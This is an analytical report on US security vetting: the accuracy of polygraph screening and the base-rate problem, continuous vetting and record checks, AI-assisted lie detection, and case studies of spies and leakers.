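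The council's committee had to judge the polygraph's validity (whether it measures what its users think it measures), particularly in screening. It found 57 studies good enough to use. Fifty were laboratory studies covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The other seven used 582 tests from the files of police and polygraph examiners. Even so, most of this research fell below the quality that the main American science funders normally require.

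Percent correct is a poor measure of a polygraph test's accuracy because it depends on how readily examiners call people deceptive and on how many liars are in the group. The committee therefore used an accuracy index, A, that covers every possible threshold for calling someone deceptive. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

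The National Research Council calculated a median A of 0.86 for the laboratory data and 0.89 for the field data. The middle half of all the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. But among studies with thresholds that flagged roughly 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The committee found that the studies' size, quality, funding and date explained little of this variation, and it found no sign that accuracy had improved over the years. It concluded that tests about specific incidents work "well above chance, though well below perfection" on people not trained to beat them.

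Most of the laboratory studies used mock crimes, in which a volunteer "steals" something on instruction and tries to hide the theft from an examiner a few minutes later. The volunteer knows exactly what the lie is, remembers it clearly and loses little if caught. The committee could not tell whether higher stakes would make the test more accurate or less. Real liars may be more afraid, but so may innocent people who could lose their careers. Experience with medical tests is discouraging, because they seldom perform as well in general use as in the studies that introduced them.

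Field studies involve real suspects but tend to overstate the polygraph's accuracy. Researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. When a guilty suspect fails, the examiner presses him, and if he confesses, the study counts the test result as correct. A guilty suspect who passes has little reason to confess, so the study may never count the examiner's mistake. Examiners also usually know something about the evidence beforehand, which can influence how they run the test and read the chart.

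Very few studies looked at screening itself. In one of the experiments by Barland, Honts and Barger (1989) that the council reviewed, examiners using general questions missed 66 percent of the guilty volunteers. The Defense Department's Test for Espionage and Sabotage did much better in a department study, with an A of 0.90. But when examiners in that study wrongly judged someone deceptive, they could look for an innocent explanation and have the person removed from the results. They did not search for such explanations among the liars they had caught, so the published error rate was too low.

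The one study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It did not meet the council's standards, but its results correspond to an A of 0.81, which would fall in the lowest quarter of the results the council used. Applicants answered questions about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. A larger and better study of this kind would be feasible, because researchers could check many of the answers against court records. It would measure how well examiners detect applicants' ordinary lies, which is a different task from detecting spies.

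### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what these accuracy figures mean for an agency, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an A of 0.90, which it considered better than polygraph screening could achieve. The agency can then choose how suspicious to be. This is the result if it sets the threshold to catch 80 percent of the spies:

| Suspicious threshold | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
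|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

And this is the result if it sets the threshold to spare nearly all loyal employees:

| Friendly threshold | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

With the suspicious threshold, the agency has to investigate the 1,606 people who fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. With the friendly threshold, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The friendly test classifies 99.5 percent of employees correctly, fewer than the 99.9 percent it would get right by passing everyone. The council found this choice between thresholds unacceptable, so it rejected reliance on polygraph screening.

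Several agencies seem to have chosen friendly thresholds. The National Research Council cited a Defense Department report on 8,784 counterintelligence tests, in which only 290 people, or about 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. Under the simple statistical model behind the tables, a test that flags 3 percent of loyal people catches a little under half of the spies if its A is 0.90, and about a quarter if its A is 0.80. The council thought that if the FBI had tested Robert Hanssen three times during his years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before anyone detected him.

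A pass on a friendly test therefore gives almost no reassurance. It lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. Yet the council found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, wrote that 27 years at the CIA had left him wary of the certainty the tests can appear to convey.

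### The chance that a flagged person is a spy

The council's tables follow from Bayes' theorem, the same rule that gives the value of a warning sign such as debt. Suppose that N people take a test, with a base rate b, a hit rate h and a false positive rate f, which is the share of loyal people whom the test flags. The test then flags h × b × N spies and f × (1 − b) × N loyal people. The chance P that a flagged person is a spy is the number of flagged spies divided by the number of flagged people. N cancels out, which leaves:

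P = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

In the suspicious version of the council's example, b is 0.001, h is 0.8 and f is about 0.16. The numerator is 0.0008 and the denominator is about 0.1606, so P is about 0.005, or one in 200.

When spies are very rare, nearly everyone flagged is loyal, and P is approximately b × h / f. Catching all ten spies instead of eight would then raise P by only a quarter, to about one in 160, while halving the false positive rate f would double it. In practice the base rate matters most, because it varies far more than the hit rate or the false positive rate.

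### What the known cases imply

The council chose a rate of one spy in 1,000 for illustration, but the public record suggests a much lower one. PERSEREC's files contain 138 people who held a clearance when they began to spy between 1947 and 2015, an average of two a year. If each spied for five years, about ten were active at any time, and if four million people held clearances, the base rate was one in 400,000. The five years is only a convenient assumption, since some spies were stopped at their first attempt and others lasted for decades.

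The next table applies the council's suspicious threshold to all four million people. The first row uses the known cases, and the others allow for spies whom nobody has caught.

| Active spies | Base rate | Spies flagged | Loyal people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 400,000 | 8 | about 640,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 40,000 | 80 | about 640,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
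| 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 800 | about 640,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,200 | about 640,000 | 1 in 200 |

The rate in the first row is a minimum, because it counts only publicly known spies. Many of the four million also never see a secret, and foreign services presumably concentrate on the intelligence agencies, where polygraph screening is most common. The true rate among people who take the test could therefore be many times higher. But the council's example would be realistic for the whole cleared workforce only if 4,000 spies were at work at once, about 400 times the number estimated from known cases.

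Polygraph screening looks better against less serious offenses because they are more common. The council thought that telling secrets to an unauthorized person, including a spouse, was probably far more common than espionage. If one employee in 20 had done so, a test with the same hit and false positive rates would be correct for one in five of the people it flagged. The agency would still have to decide whether to screen for disclosures to spouses.

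### The same limit applies to any test

The formula applies equally to a psychological questionnaire, a credit check or a computer program that looks for odd behavior, and the council said its conclusions hold for any method of similar accuracy. If one person in 400,000 is a spy and a test catches 80 percent of spies, it can wrongly flag only one loyal person in 500,000 for half its flags to be right.

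Even confirming that a test had a false positive rate below one in 500,000 would be hard. If researchers test n loyal people and the test flags none of them, a standard statistical rule says they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. They would therefore have to test 1.5 million loyal people without a single false positive.

An agency can get around the problem by testing only people it already has some reason to suspect. The council compared two uses of a test with an A of 0.80 that catches half of all liars. In a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are lying, compared with only 0.4 percent in a workforce with one spy in 1,000. About 40 CIA employees knew of all the cases that Ames betrayed. If one of them was the spy, roughly one in ten of those who failed the same test would be guilty. That would give investigators a short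 list, but not nearly enough evidence to accuse anyone. Leak inquiries have a similar advantage if few people saw the leaked material, although the Pentagon's 2026 inquiry tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*).

An agency could also reduce false positives by giving everyone who fails the polygraph a second, more accurate test, as doctors sometimes do when they screen for a rare disease. Suppose an agency investigated all 1,606 people who failed in the council's example, and the investigation exposed nine in ten of the spies among them while wrongly implicating one in 100 of the loyal employees. It would end up with about seven spies and 16 loyal employees, a manageable number. But the council knew of no follow-up test accurate enough to do this. A second polygraph is a poor substitute, because someone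 who reacted out of anxiety the first time may well do so again. An investigator who knows that an employee failed may also read innocent facts as signs of guilt, as the FBI did with the CIA officer it suspected instead of Hanssen.

Deliberate evasion could make all of these figures worse, and the council warned that the most dangerous spies would have the strongest motive to try it and the most help in doing so.

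### What the agencies reply

Agencies that use the polygraph seldom defend it on accuracy alone. They also cite the admissions people make during the session, the test's deterrent effect, and the rule that a result is only one factor in a decision.

A 2011 Defense Department study counted 43,434 polygraph examinations in a year, most of them for screening, and 3,903 admissions of misconduct, or about nine for every hundred tests. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the admissions ranged from minor security infractions to serious felonies and that, according to the study, most of the information would not otherwise have come to light. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Intel Agencies Stand By Polygraph Procedures* (2012) quotes the study's conclusion that the polygraph "both quantitatively and qualitatively contributes to better personnel security".

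That total would be better evidence of how well the polygraph catches spies if it counted espionage separately and came with a comparison. An agency could randomly assign some applicants to the usual session and others to an equally long and searching interview without the polygraph, then check the admissions against records. If 9 percent of 5,000 applicants made admissions with the polygraph and 7 percent of another 5,000 made them without it, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. The trial would need 10,000 people, about as many as the department tested in three months.

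Admissions can also mislead the examiner. In several of the experiments the council reviewed, examiners could tell better than chance that someone was lying but could not reliably tell which question the lie concerned. An examiner may therefore question an employee about the wrong subject, hear about a trivial lapse and consider the reaction explained. For this reason, the council advised examiners to treat a strong reaction as a possible sign of deception on any of the questions.

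The council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some people but was struck by how little research there was on this. Deterrence, like confession, depends on people believing that the test works. Expressing more confidence in the polygraph may make it more useful against nervous applicants, but it also makes an agency's own managers more likely to trust a spy who passed.

At least one agency has treated a polygraph result as decisive for some applicants, not as one input among several. In 2019 the acting head of the Drug Enforcement Administration announced that it would not hire special agents or intelligence research specialists who received a "significant response" result or a finding that they had tried to beat the test, according to DOJ OIG's *Management Advisory Memorandum* (2023). The council recommended using a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, and most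 of the people such a rule excludes for possible espionage would be innocent of it. The rule might still be reasonable if the agency had plenty of good candidates and lost little by turning one away.

The Department of Energy went furthest in accepting the council's criticism. Some members of Congress complained that its first changes were inadequate, and in October 2006 it stopped screening applicants and employees without a specific cause. The causes include signs of undisclosed foreign relationships, an assignment for which another agency requires the test, and random selection. The number of people subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

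### Unresolved results at the FBI

Agencies also need a way to deal with people who fail. In March 2018, DOJ OIG summarized a classified report on how the FBI handled "unresolved" results, in which the examiner alleged deception or an attempt to beat the test. The FBI took an average of 357 days to investigate and decide an employee's case. One investigation lasted more than 900 days, according to DOJ OIG's *A Message from the Inspector General* (2018).

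Some FBI employees kept their access to highly sensitive information for long periods despite being unable to pass multiple polygraph tests, and the FBI did not carry out the risk assessments that its policy required. Its central records of polygraph cases were incomplete and sometimes lacked the information that explained the results. Investigators did not always share what they had learned with the offices responsible for employee misconduct. The FBI was much stricter with applicants, and in a sample of 12 cases it followed its policy of making no job offer to anyone whose result remained unresolved.

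Leaving most of these employees in place was probably fair to them, since very few could have been spies given the base rate. The CIA had earlier been harsher. At one point it had several hundred unresolved cases and had in effect suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years, which the Webster commission said had a devastating effect on morale. Neither agency had a quick and accurate way to find out which of the people who failed were dangerous. Without one, an agency gains little security from a failed test, because it must either sideline hundreds of loyal people or leave a possible spy at work for a year. The FBI could at least have done the risk assessments, which would have let it limit an employee's access to the most damaging files during the inquiry.

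### Research since 2003

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of polygraph examiners in the United States, disputes the council's pessimism. It has cited 80 research projects since 1980 that reported accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. It concedes that most concerned specific incidents, but sees no reason to expect much lower accuracy in screening, because the instrument records the same bodily responses. Its argument leaves out the difference in questions between the two kinds of test, which was the council's main reason for expecting screening to do worse.

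The percentage of correct results can differ from A. With an A of 0.90, 84 percent of results were correct in the council's first table and 99.5 percent in the second. Some supporters say the council's analysis shows an accuracy of 90 percent or better, but *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a review by the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, rejects this as a misreading. They examined the studies published since 2003 and concluded that the quality of research had changed little and that the council's main conclusions still stood.

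Researchers have reported higher accuracy in more recent experiments, but these still used mock crimes. Celniak and colleagues randomly assigned 39 people in Kraków to be guilty or innocent. The guilty took a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered his office and copied examination questions from his email. Everyone then took a concealed information test twice, once with a polygraph and once with a camera that tracked their eyes. The polygraph examiner classified 88.2 percent of people correctly, and a machine learning program using the eye movements classified 94.9 percent correctly.

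The polygraph figure leaves out five people for whom the examiner reached no conclusion. He judged 30 of the remaining 34 correctly, or 77 percent of all 39. The program classified 37 of the 39 correctly. The difference between the program's two errors and the examiner's four is too small to establish which method is better, though being able to classify everyone would be a practical advantage of the program. Both methods relied on details of a known theft, which are not available when screening for espionage.

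### AI-assisted lie detection

Developers have long tried to replace the examiner's reading of the charts with software, partly because examiners get tired and have biases. Heo and Hwang trained a neural network on 78 recordings from volunteers in South Korea, some of whom had taken a ring from a desk drawer in a mock theft. The network was designed to detect patterns in breathing, blood pressure, pulse and skin conductance that older programs, which added up a few measurements, could miss. Heo and Hwang report that it detected 96.8 percent of deceptive responses and that 97.0 percent of the responses it flagged were deceptive.

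These figures are impressive for a mock theft, but the second depends on the base rate. About 54 percent of the 702 sets of questions in the data involved a lie, which implies that the network wrongly flagged about 3.5 percent of the truthful ones. If it did equally well in the council's workforce of 10,000, it would catch nearly all ten spies and flag about 350 loyal employees, so fewer than 3 percent of the people it flagged would be spies. If only one employee in 400,000 were a spy, about one in 14,000 of the people flagged would be. The network would still be a large improvement on the council's example if it were as accurate on a general question about a whole career as it was on questions about a stolen ring.

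Training software on real screening sessions raises a different problem, because nobody knows which people were lying. Developers can treat an experienced examiner's opinion as the right answer, as Asonov and colleagues proposed in work on finding examiners' errors. A reply to them, *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, objects that a second examiner can only agree or disagree with the first, and that a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Software trained this way could make examiners more consistent, but it would also learn any mistakes they share.

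The Pentagon has tested eye-tracking for vetting. DCSA's polygraph center began with EyeDetect, a commercial system that computes a credibility score by using infrared cameras to measure a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying it on staff in specialized training. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, the results were mixed. The center then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a government-owned scoring program, and Congress added $3 million for the work in fiscal 2023. The fiscal 2026 budget still describes plans to collect field data but lists no new money. As of 2025, no government-wide directive authorized adjudicators to use such scores in clearance decisions.

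Plans for other kinds of AI are less clear. Declassified slides and earlier Pentagon statements indicated that, as of July 2026, the department was preparing tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After reporters asked about criticism from scientists and lawyers, DCSA said that its current polygraph research did not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of facial expressions or voices. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, noted that the agency did not address another project in the slides, which used AI to look for deceptive patterns in spoken and written language. Developers could test such a tool on volunteers who lie on instruction, or on applicants whose debts and arrests appear in public records. To test it on espionage, they would need interviews with people who were spying at the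 time, and very few are available from known cases.

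## What monitoring after clearance adds

Most known spies began spying after an agency had cleared them. This suggests that agencies should spend less on vetting applicants and more on monitoring current staff. Known cases provide a first test of this idea, because public accounts often describe what led investigators to the spy.

### How investigators found known spies

*Treason 101*, a US security-awareness guide, reports that about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage were exposed by defectors or by American agents or friends inside the foreign intelligence service. A spy can do little to guard against such sources. The FBI arrested Robert Lipka in 1996, 30 years after he left the NSA and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

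The FBI has caught many others by watching foreign embassies and intelligence officers. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, studied 139 Americans charged with spying. Since 1976, at least 16 of them had telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in and offered to sell secrets. FBI agents met all of them, bought the material and arrested them.

No published study counts every route, and some cases involved more than one. These are the best figures available:

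| What exposed the spy | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A source in the foreign service | About half of cleared Americans arrested | Robert Hanssen |
| Surveillance of embassies and foreign officers, often followed by a sting | At least 16 at the Soviet embassy since 1976 | Thomas Cavanagh |
| A spouse, relative or friend | Not counted | John Walker, reported by his former wife |
| A colleague | Not counted | Michael Allen |
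| An audit of money or computer logs | Not counted | Aldrich Ames |
| A routine reinvestigation | None by 2001 | David Boone lost his access, but nobody suspected him of spying |

Herbig and Wiskoff wrote that vetting had not identified ongoing espionage. According to GAO's *DOD Personnel*, courts convicted 80 federal employees and contractors of espionage between 1982 and September 1999, all of whom had been through a background investigation and held a clearance.

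Recruiting sources in Moscow and watching the Soviet embassy are counterintelligence work directed at foreign services, and neither requires an agency to monitor its own staff. So the record supports spending money after people join, but much of the success came from activities that have little to do with vetting.

Surveillance of foreign services also seems to have improved. Taylor and Snow found that 23 percent of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught at their first attempt, compared with 38 percent of those detected from 1978 on. They give much of the credit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special court to approve wiretaps in secret. The court issued an average of 530 orders a year between 1980 and 1994, whereas attorneys general had approved about 177 national security wiretaps a year before the law. But the kind of person who tried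 to spy changed in the same period, and the 1980s brought many clumsy volunteers who would have been easy to catch under the old rules too.

Watching embassies works much less well against spies whom a foreign service has recruited. All but one of the recruited Americans in Herbig and Wiskoff's files passed information. Recruits presumably get a safe way to communicate from the start, so they never have to telephone an embassy.

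### Colleagues who report and colleagues who don't

Colleagues can see behavior that databases don't record. Michael Allen, a retired Navy radioman working as a photocopy clerk at an American base in the Philippines, passed classified documents to Philippine intelligence. The Navy arrested him in 1986 after his colleagues reported him. Colleagues of Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force sergeant in Berlin, saw him photographing documents but did nothing, and he went on spying for East Germany.

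Photographing secret papers is a far better warning sign than debt or drinking, because hardly any loyal employee does it. The colleague who reported Leandro Aragoncillo at the FBI had also noticed a specific act, a search unrelated to his group's work. Employees told to report coworkers who seem troubled have to make a much harder judgment, and most of the coworkers they report will be innocent.

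Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that colleagues' reports had led to the arrest of some spies, and that others had kept spying because colleagues were reluctant to report them. But reports help little if nobody acts on them. A colleague told the CIA about Ames's house, and a relative told the FBI about Hanssen's cash, years before either man was arrested.

The armed services used to depend heavily on supervisors to notice and report trouble. *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services* (Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford, 1991) reviewed the rules and existing research as part of a project that also surveyed 60 military installations. That research indicated that supervisors and commanders reported too little and that some security staff had received no training. The review also found that the regulations assumed strong links between general unreliability, neglect of security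 duties and the loss of secrets, but nobody had worked out what those links were. It recommended research on them and suggested that the services look into automating their records.

### From credit reports to automated checks

PERSEREC worked on automating record checks. *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013) traces this work to 1989, when clerks printed out credit reports, compared them by hand and microfilmed the bad ones. A program introduced in 1994 did this automatically and paid for itself within three weeks. Ames's arrest that year drew attention to cash transactions. Banks must report those above $10,000 to the Treasury, and they had reported three of his. From 1996, Defense Department investigators checked these reports automatically when someone sought a clearance.

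The system that grew out of this work, ACES, drew on more than 40 government and commercial databases. In an early trial, researchers checked 18,000 recently investigated people against 15 sources that investigators did not normally use. They found 36 people who had not disclosed that the military had discharged them as unsuitable, and three whose banks had reported them for suspicious transactions.

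Later pilots tested how many people the system would flag:

| Test | People checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2002 | 9,700 | 9.3 percent |
| Defense Department, 2004–2005 | 12,710 | 3 percent |
| Homeland Security staff between investigations, 2007–2008 | 6,395 | 4.3 percent |

More than half of the adjudicators surveyed in the Air Force test complained that the system sent them too many minor problems. PERSEREC raised the financial thresholds, and the share flagged fell to about 5 percent. In the Defense Department test, adjudicators learned something new in about 81 percent of the flagged cases and took some action in 23 percent. If the 23 percent rate held for everyone flagged, adjudicators took action on about 90 of the 12,710 people, or 0.7 percent.

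The Defense Department then expanded its own pilot, with plans to add half a million people for a total of a million, according to Federal News Network. By the fall of 2021 the department had enrolled all its clearance holders, and by January 2025 about four million people across the government were enrolled, according to Government Executive's *Officials say federal employee background check system overhaul is finally on the right track* (2025). The same article described years of costly delay in building the computer system for Trusted Workforce 2.0, the government's name for the reform.

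Most of those not yet enrolled in continuous vetting have "public trust" jobs, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but could not harm national security. The Performance Accountability Council reported that 54 percent of people in these jobs were enrolled in mid-2026, up from 35 percent a quarter earlier. It rated the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late. Cleared staff are now at the second of three planned stages, and the council expects them to reach the third in fiscal 2028.

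### What happens when a record changes

Suppose the police arrest the engineer for drunk driving two years after she received her Top Secret clearance. Continuous vetting would handle the arrest roughly as follows.

Once an employer has enrolled a cleared employee, the monitoring system has the details needed to find her in other databases. According to a Department of Defense notice, these records include criminal history, financial behavior, employment, education, immigration and foreign travel. To detect arrests, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is also phasing in Rap Back, a service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and sends a notice when the police take a matching set.

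Automated rules then determine whether the new record is serious enough for an alert. Adjudicators, policy officials and counterintelligence specialists wrote the ACES rules together. A late credit card payment might not trigger an alert, but an arrest or a large unpaid debt would.

DCSA staff review the alert, confirm that the record belongs to the engineer, and check whether anyone has already reported the arrest. If the information is new and serious, they tell her security manager. An investigator may then interview her and collect the police report, and an adjudicator applies the usual guidelines to decide whether she keeps her clearance.

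Some cases move much faster. In the summer of 2021, DCSA received an alert about a warrant for attempted murder and felony assault, issued over an incident the previous day. The suspect's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. DCSA passed the information to the police and the suspect's security manager. According to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, the police caught the suspect, who also lost access to classified information.

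### Earlier news of debts and arrests

An automated check can find an arrest within days. With reinvestigations every five years, an arrest that nobody reports would go undiscovered for two and a half years on average, assuming it is equally likely to happen at any point in the cycle. Under the ten-year cycle that once applied to Secret clearances, the average delay would have been five years.

The old schedule was also predictable. John Walker retired from the Navy because he doubted he could pass another reinvestigation, according to a biography that Herbig and colleagues cite. Retiring ended his access, but he went on selling secrets that friends and relatives obtained for him.

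Automated checks miss some of what interviews find. In the Homeland Security pilot, ACES found nothing in 30 cases where a full investigation had identified a problem. In 16 of those cases, only the interview with the employee had revealed it. None of the 30 people lost a clearance or failed to get one, so the problems were probably minor. But interviews with colleagues produced some of the most worrying information about Ames in 1991. Now that DCSA has ended routine reinvestigations, investigators may never interview the colleagues of an employee whose records stay clean.

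The current program's results are harder to determine. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) charts the number of alerts each quarter and separates new information from previously reported problems, but does not give the number of alerts that led to a revoked clearance. The council could publish that figure if agencies kept reliable records, but GAO found in 2025 that much of their clearance data was unreliable.

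### Has continuous vetting found a spy?

There is very little public evidence that continuous vetting discovers espionage. The results Herbig and colleagues report for the pilots completed by early 2012 are debts, arrests, undisclosed discharges and similar problems. In 2004, PERSEREC studied what ACES had found for counterintelligence units, but the Defense Department restricted the report to official use.

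Officials have publicized one case that comes closer. In January 2021, three days after enrolling someone in continuous vetting, DCSA received an alert that another agency was investigating the person for possible terrorism, including planned attacks on US facilities, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. The alert was useful because the person's security office might not have known about the investigation otherwise. But continuous vetting only passed on information about a suspected plot that the other agency had already discovered.

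Continuous vetting may work even though no success has been publicized. PERSEREC's files contain about two people a year who held a clearance when they began to spy, which suggests roughly ten new cases in the five years since the Defense Department enrolled everyone. If continuous vetting had a 10 percent chance of exposing each of them, the chance that it had exposed none would be about one in three. With a 25 percent chance of exposing each, it would be about 6 percent. The government may also keep a success secret to protect an investigation.

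There are better reasons to expect little from monitoring. Herbig found that 68 percent of those who began spying from 1990 on received no payment, so banks had no spying income to report. Some of these spies had debts, but so do many loyal people. PERSEREC also judged ACES by whether it found the problems that adjudicators and investigators cared about. That is a sensible test of an automated background check, but it doesn't answer the 1991 question of how those problems relate to the loss of secrets.

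### AI-assisted vetting in 2026

Much of the present system's automation consists of fixed rules. A service called eVetting decides simple cases without human review, and 39 agencies were using it by mid-2026, up from 34 the year before. DiMolfetta reported in June that DCSA also hopes to have AI make many of the smaller decisions.

AI could be especially useful after an alert. The CIA took years to match Ames's bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. An AI system with access to both sets of records could make that comparison in minutes and do the same for thousands of other employees. That would make it practical to look closely at everyone who triggers an alert, and the agency might clear an innocent person within a day. The agency would still have to obtain the bank records and let the system read them alongside the agency's operational files.

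### Watching what people do with secrets

Software on a classified network can record which files a person opens, what they search for, and what they print or copy. The national insider threat policy of November 2012 lists this monitoring of computer use separately from the continued evaluation of personnel security information, according to the Federal Register's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2014).

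A computer log can record part of a betrayal, whereas a credit check is used to find a possible motive for one. For example, logs recorded Hanssen's searches for his own name, but nobody reviewed them.

Direct evidence of this kind can reduce the base-rate problem considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of four million cleared people are spies and that eight of the ten open files far outside their duties. If one loyal person in 10,000 does the same, flagging everyone who does so catches eight spies and about 400 loyal people, so about one flagged person in 50 is a spy. A rule that flagged 3 percent of loyal people, as ACES did in the Defense Department test, would flag about 120,000 of them. Even if it also caught eight spies, only about one flagged person in 15,000 would be a spy.

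In real logs, the rate of innocent but unusual activity could be much higher than one in 10,000, because analysts change projects, cover for absent colleagues and follow leads into unfamiliar subjects. A careful spy can also avoid behaving unusually. Ames's job gave him a legitimate reason to read the files on the sources he betrayed. To catch someone in his position, an agency might have to notice what he carried out of the building.

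### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance. He was an information technology specialist in its Insider Threat Division, which was supposed to catch employees who spy or leak secrets. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, which The Washington Post identified as Germany, and offered it classified information. He wrote that he did not share the Trump administration's values.

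The foreign government told the United States about Laatsch's offer. The FBI opened its investigation in March 2025 after receiving a tip, according to *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia. Laatsch had attached photographs of his identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but investigators identified him from other details still visible on one card.

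An undercover FBI agent then posed as a representative of the foreign government. Laatsch copied documents by hand at his desk, spending 40 to 60 minutes on many of them, and hid the notes in his socks or at the bottom of his lunch box. On May 1 he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. He later transferred more than 20 others electronically. The FBI arrested him on May 29, 2025. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, and a judge will sentence him on January 27, 2027, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He could receive life in prison.

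Cameras at the agency recorded Laatsch writing and hiding the notes. But the published footage dates from mid-April onward, when the FBI was already investigating him, and ClearanceJobs noted that it was unclear whether the agency had installed the cameras specifically to watch him. The footage is good evidence that a camera can record hand copying, which a computer log would show only as someone reading a document, but it doesn't show that the agency would have noticed the copying without the tip.

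Continuous vetting had little chance of finding Laatsch. He said he did not need money and asked instead about citizenship of the foreign country. A credit report would not show his anger at the administration that took office in 2025, and vetting in 2019 could not have found it.

He also told the undercover agent that his job would make it hard for colleagues to open a case on him in secret, because they would have to change his permissions and he would notice. An agency can reduce this danger by having a separate office monitor the people who run the monitoring system, using logs that those people cannot see or edit.

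Jonathan Toebbe was caught in much the same way. In 2020 he and his wife offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil, and Toebbe boasted about how he had avoided the Navy's insider threat program. Brazil informed the United States. Both men chose governments that valued good relations with Washington more than stolen secrets, whereas Russia or China would not have reported the offer.

### The costs of constant checking

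Every alert takes someone's time, even if it turns out to be trivial. In the spring quarter of 2026, the number of follow-up investigations waiting at DCSA because of continuous vetting alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000. The Performance Accountability Council warned that the growing backlog could slow background investigations in general. Finding problems early is also less useful if they then wait months for an investigator.

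The delay can also hurt employees who have done nothing wrong. In September 2026, ExecutiveGov reported complaints from industry that unresolved alerts had kept some people from moving to new jobs or programs. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people involved. About 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled at the time, roughly a quarter of the total.

Agencies can reduce alerts by raising the thresholds, as PERSEREC did after the Air Force test, but this risks missing a small sign that would have mattered alongside others, such as one of Ames's cash deposits.

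Constant checking may also encourage people to hide their problems. Fear for his career reportedly kept James Hall from returning to an alcohol program. An employee may pay for counseling in cash or borrow from a friend instead of a bank. Employees who distrust the security office may not report concerns about a colleague, and such reports have caught spies. The published results of the ACES pilots cover problems found, time and cost, but not whether staff became less willing to speak up.

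The 1991 review suggested ways to limit this damage. It looked at special programs for people in particularly sensitive jobs and found that the most promising features included a thorough annual review, the right to a lawyer at hearings, and ways to move people out of sensitive work without punishing them. An employee would have much less reason to hide a divorce if she could give up access for six months and keep her salary.

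## Whether vetting predicts leaks to the press and public

US agencies built much of their present computer monitoring in response to leaks rather than espionage. In 2010 an Army private gave the website WikiLeaks more than 700,000 classified documents, and the following year President Obama ordered every federal agency to set up an insider threat program. In vetting, adjudicators still apply the same guidelines to possible spies and possible leakers. That works only if spies and leakers share something an investigator can see in advance.

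### Seven leakers in PERSEREC's files

Seven of the 209 people in PERSEREC's 2017 report are there because they leaked.

| Person and post | What they disclosed, and to whom | What led investigators to them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Franklin, Iran specialist at the Defense Department | Intelligence and policy debates on Iran and Iraq, to two pro-Israel lobbyists | FBI surveillance |
| Matthew Diaz, Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay | Names of 551 detainees, to a legal rights group | The recipient gave the list to a court |
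| Shamai Leibowitz, FBI contract linguist | Transcripts of FBI wiretaps at the Israeli embassy, to a blogger | An FBI inquiry soon after the leak |
| Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst | War logs, diplomatic cables and a video, to WikiLeaks | An online confidant |
| Stephen Kim, contractor at the State Department | A CIA analysis of North Korea, to a Fox News reporter | Badge, phone and email records |
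| John Kiriakou, former CIA officer | A covert officer's name, to a reporter | His emails |
| Donald Sachtleben, FBI contract bomb technician | The FBI's study of a bomb from Yemen, to the Associated Press | Reporters' phone records |

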